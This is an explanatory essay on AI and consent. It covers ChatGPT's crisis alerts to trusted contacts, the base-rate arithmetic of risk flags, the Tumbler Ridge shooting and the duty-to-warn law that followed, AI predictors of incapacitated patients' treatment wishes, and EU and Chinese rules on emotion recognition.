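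A crisis is therefore a bad time to suggest the feature, both for the practical task of setting it up and for the quality of the user's consent. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could ask everyone who opens an account, as a doctor's receptionist asks for an emergency contact, and let people decline. This would keep the feature optional while giving far more people the choice.

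### Why most flags would be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This figure is only a rough proxy for the share of users at serious risk, since it includes some people who are in no danger and omits some who are in danger but don't write about it. It still illustrates how rare the cases are that any detector must find.

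A hypothetical detector screens a million users, of whom 1,500 are at serious risk. It flags 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. The detector is good, but the people it is meant to find are so rare that the 1% of everyone else it wrongly flags far outnumber them. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its system to a test for a rare disease, and accepts some false alarms in order to find a useful share of real cases.

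Catching every person at risk would barely raise the share of correct flags, to 13%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and make 57% of the flags correct. The usual way to raise specificity is to require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, which means missing more of the people in danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes similar misses, in which its systems failed to block harmful content, usually because an automated classifier had underestimated how severe it was.

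Apart from any question of consent, the opt-in makes each flag more likely to be right, because people who have been suicidal before have more reason to sign up. If 2% of enrolled users were at serious risk, the original detector would correctly flag 18,000 people per million and wrongly flag 9,800, so 65% of its flags would be right. Switching the feature on for everybody would reach more people in danger but would lower that share back to 12%.

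Whether 12% is too low depends on what happens after a flag. There are about 7.4 wrong flags for each right one, so sending an alert for every flag does more good than harm only if the average correct alert does more than 7.4 times as much good as the average wrong one does harm. That seems plausible when the alert goes to a sister, who calls her brother and finds that he was writing a short story, especially since many people who are wrongly flagged will still be miserable and glad of the call. It is much less plausible when the alert sends two police officers to his door.

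### What the reviewers add

OpenAI's reviewers read each flagged case before deciding whether to send an alert. Suppose they pass on 90% of the correct flags and reject 90% of the wrong ones. They would then send 1,215 correct alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones, so 55% of alerts would be right, compared with 12% without review. They would send no alert for 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, because either the detector or a reviewer missed them.

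Those reviewers may be unrealistically good. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues analysed fifty years of research on suicide and found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging danger is a different and harder task, so they would probably not agree more often on it.

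Review means that strangers read what people wrote at their worst moments. In the example, reviewers would look at the cases of 11,335 people, 9,985 of whom were not at serious risk. The student agreed in March that his sister might get a short message. He may not have pictured an OpenAI reviewer reading his account of why he wanted to die, though the announcement does describe this review. A small team can also review only a small number of users. NPR estimates from OpenAI's figures that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If a million of them were at serious risk, the same detector applied to everyone would wrongly flag more than six million others every week.

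ChatGPT can avoid some of this inference by asking users directly. Clinicians ask people whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and a 2014 review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found no sign that asking makes suicidal thoughts more likely. A novelist would usually clear up the misunderstanding in one reply. Someone hiding a plan could also give an innocent explanation, so ChatGPT shouldn't always accept a denial.

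### Whether an earlier choice can bind someone in a crisis

Suppose the student is told that OpenAI may contact his sister, and he replies that he doesn't want her to know. In March he gave advance consent, which is permission for something to be done later, when he might be unwilling to agree, as he is now.

Psychiatrists and philosophers have debated this problem for decades under the name of Ulysses contracts. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder want a similar arrangement because they know that when they become manic they will feel wonderful, refuse treatment and perhaps spend all their money. While well, they sign a document asking their doctors to treat them when they are manic, in hospital if necessary,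 even if they object. Dutch law has provided for such documents since 2008.

In a survey of people with bipolar disorder in Britain, reported by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, 82% of the 565 who explained their views endorsed these directives, mostly because they knew that illness distorted their thinking. Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere argued in 2005 that a Ulysses contract can protect what a person really cares about from an episode of illness that hides it. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in the early 1980s that psychiatrists could use such a contract to confine people who now rejected it and didn't meet the ordinary legal test for confinement.

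The student can remove his sister as his Trusted Contact in settings whenever he likes, so the feature isn't a Ulysses contract. OpenAI warns him before it alerts her, which gives him a chance to remove her that night. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement whether removing her would stop an alert that reviewers were already considering.

There is a fair argument for letting users make these alerts more binding. A message to a sister is a far smaller imposition than a stay on a hospital ward. If the student objects because his sister has a new baby and he thinks she would be better off without his problems, his objection may come from the belief that Lockman described. He may have set up the alert in March with such a night in mind. Sending it despite his objection would be at most soft paternalism.

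But the psychiatric arrangement has two justifications that this one lacks. First, a doctor who knows the patient examines her and decides that she can no longer make the decision. OpenAI's reviewers never meet the student, and many people with suicidal thoughts can still decide who should hear about them. Second, the patient with bipolar disorder has usually been through several episodes, so she knows what she will say when she is ill and why she wants people to ignore it. A student who has never been in a crisis can only guess what he will say. People like those in Whiteside's focus groups have a much better claim to bind themselves than he does.

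His reason for objecting also matters. If he writes that his sister has moved in with a man who reads her phone and has threatened him, a reviewer should respect the objection, because this situation didn't exist when he gave permission in March.

One workable version would let users opt in, when they sign up, to a 24-hour delay on removing a contact. A reviewer could lift the delay in a case like that of the violent boyfriend. Some people would still be stuck for a day with a contact they had good reason to drop, and would have to explain why to a stranger at OpenAI.

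### The account that OpenAI banned

The alerts described so far are meant to protect the user. OpenAI also looks for users who may hurt others, and in those cases the user doesn't nominate a contact and isn't expected to consent.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, the chats described scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees urged the company to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that, based on what it could see at the time, the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a report to the police.

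On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and a teacher before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia says 27 people were wounded. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

It can make sense to ban a user on weaker evidence than a police report would need, because a wrongly reported user may face armed officers, which is much worse than losing a chatbot. Someone who describes a shooting may intend it, be frightened of her own thoughts, or be writing a screenplay, and the words can look much the same. But a ban on its own protects the company's product more than it protects anybody in the town. After the ban, OpenAI could also no longer watch the conversation under a name it had already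 flagged.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will treat violence as a possible imminent risk, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

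In the letter, O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so it began before the attack. If the new criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI seems not to have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Reviewing old cases would have been tedious and mostly fruitless, but it might have brought this one to the police in time to matter. Nobody can know what the police would have done with it.

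Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. The main new allegation, described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but its public relations team overruled them. OpenAI calls this false and denies that public relations played any part. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

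British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI then asked the American court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quoting the motions). Days later, the province itself sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, by kylaleelawyer, argues that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

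### The therapist's duty to protect

The closest precedent for these claims comes from therapy. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's health service that he meant to kill a young woman when she returned from a trip abroad. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

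Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient seriously threatens someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The majority accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy, but held that it must give way when a patient endangers the public.

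Two of the judges raised objections that also apply to chatbots. Justice William Clark thought that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, making the public less safe. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable because they had predicted violence, but he rejected holding therapists liable for failing to predict it. He argued that psychiatrists were so bad at predicting violence that there was no professional standard to hold them to.

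California later narrowed the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court considered a county that had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. He killed one within a day of his release. The court found no duty to warn, because the threat didn't point to an identifiable victim. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to disclose the danger posed by a man who had described to him a plan to murder prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. No individual was named, but the court found the group clear enough to permit disclosure. It did not say that the psychiatrist had to disclose.

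### Whether AI companies should have the same duty

The case for extending the duty to OpenAI is partly that, like a therapist, it receives confidences that hardly anyone else hears. It also already searches them for danger and pays trained people to judge what it finds, so it can hardly claim, as a telephone company might, not to know what its customers talk about. Giansante adds that the law doesn't let banks decide when to report suspected money laundering, and argues that companies which set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong will tend to do nothing. A former member of OpenAI's investigations team similarly complained to Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are the people who make money from them.

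However, a therapist can ask a patient what he meant, watch his face and see him again, while an OpenAI reviewer has only the text. Plans to kill someone are also much rarer than suicide risk, so a larger share of flags would be false. If one user in a million is planning to kill somebody, only about one in 11,000 flags from the detector described earlier would be correct. This is a good argument against sending automated flags to the police, but a weaker defence of what happened in June 2025, when people had already read the chats and were deciding what to do about one account.

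A rule copied from California's current law might not have covered that account unless the chats pointed to identifiable victims. A rule broad enough to cover it would also cover many people who describe violence without naming anyone.

Some of them would benefit from confiding. New parents quite often have sudden, horrifying and unwanted thoughts of hurting their baby. These thoughts seldom mean that the baby is in danger, but many parents are too ashamed to mention them to a doctor. A mother who asks ChatGPT about them needs to hear that they are common and treatable. If she has read that OpenAI reports violent thoughts to the police, she may not ask. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, worries that the users most at risk will find ways around detection. Someone planning an attack can switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where nobody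 reviews his conversations, while the mother will probably stop asking.

Some evidence suggests that Justice Clark was right about therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted a mandatory duty to warn, and found in 2014 that the duty was followed by about 5% more homicides. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The exact figure deserves little weight, because states differ in many ways that such a comparison can miss, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist. The finding is still a reason to doubt that more reporting automatically makes people safer.

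The effects of a duty would depend on its wording. If it covered what a company should have noticed, as the *Tarasoff* ruling did, OpenAI would have to scan everything and report anything doubtful. An Epoch Times opinion piece on Canada's proposed chatbot rules predicts a similar result from vague obligations backed by fines of up to 3% of global revenue. A duty covering only what the company's staff had actually concluded, which was Justice Mosk's position, would be fairer to users, but the company could escape it by hiring fewer reviewers.

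Mosk's rule with that loophole closed is probably the better option. The law would require a company of OpenAI's size to have trained reviewers and to report when they conclude that a user seriously threatens someone's life. People outside the company would write the criteria. The first report could also go to someone other than the police. Giansante mentions talks between Altman and the Canadian government about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Under this rule, the Tumbler Ridge cases would depend on what OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025, which the two sides dispute.

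Canada's government has proposed milder rules in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Under the bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The chatbot provisions don't require operators to notify the police, but operators would have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for doing so and how many times they have done it. The new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

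Publishing the criteria would at least let outsiders criticise them before the next attack and let users know what they risk by confiding in ChatGPT. But a teenager who told ChatGPT that she intended to shoot people would get a referral to a crisis service, and OpenAI would still decide whether to tell anyone else. As of 5 December 2026, the parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

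## Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would choose

The student in crisis could at least tell ChatGPT that he didn't want his sister to know. A patient in a coma can't object to anything, so somebody else has to decide whether she stays on a ventilator. In many countries, doctors ask a close relative to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if she were able to. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, give the example of starting dialysis for a comatose patient. The relative's own opinion of dialysis isn't supposed to matter. (The main alternative, the best-interests standard, looks for the option that would do most for the patient's well-being.)

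*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on that decision. The question is easy to answer if the patient left an advance directive (a document stating which treatments she would want) that covers her situation, but most people never write one. Several groups of researchers now propose using AI to help answer the question, which would make a model's inference about a patient's mind a reason to keep her alive or let her die.

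### How often relatives are right

To test how well relatives predict a patient's choices, researchers ask people who can still decide what they would want in hypothetical medical situations, then ask their relatives to guess the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen decision-makers. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. Decision-makers picked by the patients did no better than those the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

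Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand seems to help less than one would hope. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites similar results. But the question is still open, because *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly more accurate guesses.

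Even 68% may overstate how well relatives predict patients' choices, because some answers are easy to guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and relatives about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, relatives guessed correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across all four scenarios, relatives were right 76.5% of the time, but their kappa never rose above 0.18. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than chance.

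Relatives make these errors partly because their own wishes influence their decisions. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for treatment, people were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. The participants were judging a fictional stranger, so a real daughter might follow her father's directive more closely, or she might be too upset to think about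 it clearly.

### From similar patients to one patient's emails

Shalowitz and colleagues compared the relatives with a very crude rule. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule used no information about the patient at all. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, it was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than average.)

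In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a detailed proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, gender, education, religion and so on. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* notes that the survey would also cover general attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want. If 90% of those people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, she probably would too.

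Critics objected that she might be one of the other 10%, and that even a correct guess would be based on her demographic group and not on anything she valued. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the P4, a predictor based on the patient's own words. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors.

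To build the P4, engineers would take an ordinary language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on text by or about one patient. That text could include her emails, social media posts and medical records, transcripts of talks with her doctor, and her answers to questionnaires or to games that make her trade one value against another. After she loses capacity, relatives could add what they know. Engineers could give the medical material more weight than, say, her shopping history by repeating it more often during training.

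Her doctors would describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want. Earp and colleagues hope it would also predict how certain she would have been and how she would want the decision made, such as how much say her family should have. They call the model a "digital psychological twin", though nobody had built one when they wrote.

### What the tests have found

The full design was still untested in April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were working on a prototype. The closest thing to a test was *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, and colleagues. It used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One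 model used only demographic data, another used data a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on data from four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest.

All three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. But the test covered a single yes-or-no question about resuscitation, and none of the models used anyone's emails. How impressive 70.6% is also depends on how evenly participants split. If 65% of them wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted yes would be 65% accurate.

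Earp and colleagues also cite a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model answer surveys as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the relatives' score is the share of answers they get right. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that does 85% as well matches 68% of them, the same as the relatives' score. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the model in that study was given the whole interview to use when answering, whereas fine-tuning blends the patient's text into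 the model's parameters, which is likely to work less well.

The evidence suggests that statistical models can predict some treatment preferences about as well as relatives can, and sometimes slightly better. It is unknown whether personal text improves these predictions much.

### A correct prediction is not a choice

Earp and colleagues argue that the P4 would respect the patient's former autonomy. She can't decide now, but she held values when she could, and following them respects her more than following someone else's idea of what is good for her. They also think that using her own writing would bring the prediction closer to her reasons than demographic data could.

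In *It is not about autonomy* (2024), Marco Annoni denies that giving a patient the "right" treatment amounts to respecting her autonomy. If it did, a doctor who correctly guessed that a competent patient would be happy to get a placebo could give her one without telling her. Nearly everybody thinks this would wrong her, because the decision was hers to make.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that a competent patient's actual choice takes priority over any prediction, which rules out the placebo, and that when she cannot choose, a decision guided by her values is the next best thing. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum, and point out that on Annoni's stricter view even an advance directive would be suspect, since it can't cover every situation.

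The reply deals with the placebo, but accepting it means accepting much of Annoni's argument. If her actual choice takes priority over a prediction even when the prediction is more faithful to her values, then choosing must matter apart from getting the result she would have chosen. A prediction doesn't involve her choosing, whereas an advance directive does, at least for the situations it covers, because she wrote it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly distinguishes preferences that a system infers from ones that a patient has formed, reflected on and authorised.

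In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), Annoni still defends the technology on other grounds. It could honour what was distinctive about a patient and ease the burden on relatives. Those seem like good reasons to use it, but they are weaker grounds for overruling a relative who disagrees.

### Reasons, old messages and the pressure to agree

Before building their own predictor, Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and that a language model can't do this. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a grandfather has said that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that without knowing why. Earp and colleagues add that the P4 could give reasons, for example by citing a 1990 email in which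 a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke.

Marchegiani objects that the family would then be better off reading the email. If the patient's files contain good evidence of what she wanted, the P4 is unnecessary, and its answer leaves out the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If they contain none, the P4 will still produce an answer worded like hers but built from patterns in other people's text. Her family couldn't tell the two cases apart. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would quote relevant passages, with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against the treatment.

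This is probably the better design for now, because relatives can check what it gives them. But the dilemma is slightly oversimplified. A woman's horror of depending on others might show in hundreds of small remarks that a search would miss, and a model might detect the pattern, though someone would have to show that it does.

Both designs depend on old text. Earp and colleagues concede that people present themselves on social media as they would like others to see them, but note that people also do this when they discuss end-of-life care with their families. Patients' wishes may also have changed since they wrote the text. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Relatives' memories also go out of date, but a daughter who saw her father last week may have noticed the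 change.

Earp and colleagues agree with one critic that the model should predict what the patient's deeper values would support, so that a morbid fear of needles wouldn't count against a drug she needs. This makes the model much harder to test, because researchers can compare a prediction with what people say they would choose, but have no similar way to check a prediction about deeper values. It also lets someone else decide which of the patient's wishes were really hers.

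Relatives may find it hard to disagree with the machine. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models sound confident whether or not they have good evidence. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* adds that doctors and families might have a moral or even legal obligation to follow an accurate predictor, and could then no longer turn to what they think is best for the patient. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to state its uncertainty, families to be free to ignore it, and people to remain responsible for the decision. Stating the uncertainty would help if the numbers were accurate. The freedom to ignore the prediction would help less, because once one relative has seen it, the others can't easily carry on as if it didn't exist.

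In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made treatment decisions for a patient who could not supported using predictors, but a common view was that relatives should determine how such decisions are made. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's wishes was no use to them.

### When the predictor and a daughter disagree

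Suppose a retired bus driver of 74 has had a severe stroke and has spent ten days on a ventilator. His doctors think there is a one in ten chance that he will talk to his family again, and even then he would need full-time care. He left no advance directive. A predictor trained on his emails and medical records estimates an 80% probability that he would want the ventilator stopped, but his daughter is sure he would want to be kept on it.

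The predictor's answer is based largely on emails the patient wrote nine years ago, after visiting his brother in a nursing home, in which he said he would rather die than live like that. His daughter remembers him saying last winter, just after her son was born, that he would put up with anything to watch the boy grow up.

If autonomy means getting what one would have chosen, then when a predictor and a relative disagree, the question is which is more likely to be right. Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time and relatives 68%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the predictor will be right in 25.6% of cases (0.80 × 0.32), and only the relative in 13.6% (0.20 × 0.68), so the predictor will be right in about 65% of their disagreements. If the predictor's accuracy is only 70.6%, the best figure from the Swiss study, that falls to 53%, which is little better than chance.

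Those are only starting odds. The conversation last winter is more recent than the emails, and the predictor had no record of it because it was spoken. If the daughter can describe it in detail, it should probably outweigh the emails. If she can say only that he's a fighter, the doctors should lean towards the predictor, and being his daughter doesn't give her opinion extra weight. Stopping the ventilator is irreversible, which is a reason to wait another week or two if the evidence is close, though he may spend that time in the condition he dreaded.

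If autonomy means having authority over the decision, the odds of predicting his choice correctly matter much less than whom he authorised to decide. He never made this decision, and a good guess about what he would have chosen is still a guess. If he had formally appointed his daughter, she should decide, even if the predictor is more accurate, because he chose her. She would still have to go by his wishes as she understands them. If he appointed nobody, she decides for him only because the law puts her next in line, and neither she nor the predictor has his authority. The doctors and the family then need some other basis for deciding, such as his interests.

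*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, similarly distinguishes autonomy as authenticity from autonomy as sovereignty. It notes that on the sovereignty view, a relative's guess is as futile as a program's, since neither helps the patient make their own decision.

The authority view gives the better answer when the patient has appointed someone. Often he hasn't, and then it gives very little guidance. It seems perverse to ignore good evidence of what he wanted because he never signed anything, so the doctors should treat both the emails and the daughter's memory as evidence. They should ask her what he said before they show her the 80% figure.

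### What consent to being modelled would settle

Suppose that at 70 he had signed a form allowing the hospital to build the predictor. The form would settle whether the predictor may read his emails, and he could have excluded some. He could also have said whether the predictor or his daughter takes priority. If he had written "follow it if it is at least 90% sure, and otherwise ask her", his daughter would decide, because the prediction is only 80% certain. People may reasonably care about how others work out their wishes, and not only about the result. But Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned how often relatives don't know what patients want.

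On the authority view, the form makes a large difference, because doctors who follow the prediction are then carrying out his instruction. But he has agreed to a method without knowing what it will predict, so he has not decided anything about ventilators. Unlike a patient who has had a blood test, he won't be able to decide what to do about the result.

The form also wouldn't show that the prediction is correct, or that he still held the same views four years later. Like other advance consent, it becomes harder to rely on if he seems to disagree when the time comes. Suppose he wakes a little and squeezes his daughter's hand whenever she asks if he wants to keep going. He may not understand the question. Earp and colleagues think that what such patients can still express deserves attention, and a signature from four years ago is a poor reason to ignore it. His emails also contain things other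 people told him in confidence, perhaps including his late wife's account of her own illness, and he can't consent on their behalf.

The people who most need a predictor are those who never got round to writing a directive, and many of them won't sign this form either. For these patients, Earp and colleagues list four options: asking the relatives for permission, using only public information, going ahead without permission, or not using the predictor. Their only recommendation is to follow existing law and ethics at first. The weakness of asking relatives is that someone like the bus driver's daughter could refuse permission if she expected the prediction to go against her.

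It may be better to use the predictor while the patient can still communicate. Earp and colleagues report other researchers' suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for him to correct. His corrections would matter because the directive would then record wishes he had approved. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a related use of AI, guiding people through conversations to put their values and the care they would want into words. Such a conversation might help him spot mistakes in the draft. Doctors have spent decades trying to get people to do similar planning, and this approach would still require the patient to read the draft.

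## Emotion recognition under European and Chinese law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even when workers or students consent. China has taken almost the opposite approach to a different kind of system, human-like chatbots offered for emotional companionship. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 require companies that offer these chatbots to notice when a user is in danger and respond.

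### What the European ban covers

The European Commission left this ban out of its 2021 proposal for the Act (Global Workplace Law and Policy, *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace*, 2025). Lawmakers added it later.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Such data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a fingerprint. The article containing the ban prohibits AI systems that infer a person's emotions, without mentioning biometric data. But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as covering only inference from biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the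 ban therefore doesn't cover inference from written text.

The guidelines treat keystrokes as covered by the ban, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to infer a worker's anger from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the words she types. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly.

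Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a haulage firm may use a camera that detects when a driver is nodding off. Software may also detect a smile or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Calling an emotion by another name doesn't avoid the rules, so a system that detects an "angry attitude" still counts as inferring an emotion.

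The Commission interprets the workplace broadly, to include recruitment and any physical or virtual space where people work, but reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic system has to be a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Monitoring staff for stress or burnout doesn't qualify, though an employer might well describe it as medical.

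It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, which appear in the definition but not in the ban itself. Software that used a man's face in video meetings to predict that he was about to resign might therefore fall outside the ban, although the Dutch data protection authority thinks it covers intentions too. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban applies to a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can detect emotions as well.

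### Outside work and education

Elsewhere, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk. The Commission's draft examples include software that analyses callers' voices for anger, cameras used to assess the mood of a concert crowd, and a smartwatch that notifies its owner that she seems sad. The watch is included even if nobody else sees the result. A companion chatbot that works only with text isn't high-risk on this ground, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be.

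Companies that make high-risk systems will have to manage the systems' risks, test their accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that summer, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A product that reaches the market before that date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The regulation also added bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, but left the emotion ban unchanged.

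For now, the Act's main duty outside work and education is to inform people that emotion recognition is being used. Since 2 August 2026, any organisation that uses it has had to tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure, though police can be exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest, for example, a pop-up before a computer game starts, warning players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the organisation is using emotion recognition, but data protection law does.

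The Commission adds that giving notice doesn't make the use lawful. This matters because notice alone gives people very little control, since someone who reads the sign at a concert door can only accept it or go home.

### How much a face reveals

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban: the science is in doubt, and employers and schools have power over people. On the science, it cites "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues had identified the same three problems in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of more than 1,000 papers on what facial movements reveal about emotion.

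Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but on average less than 30% of the time. Specificity is how often the face indicates only that emotion. People also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad pun.

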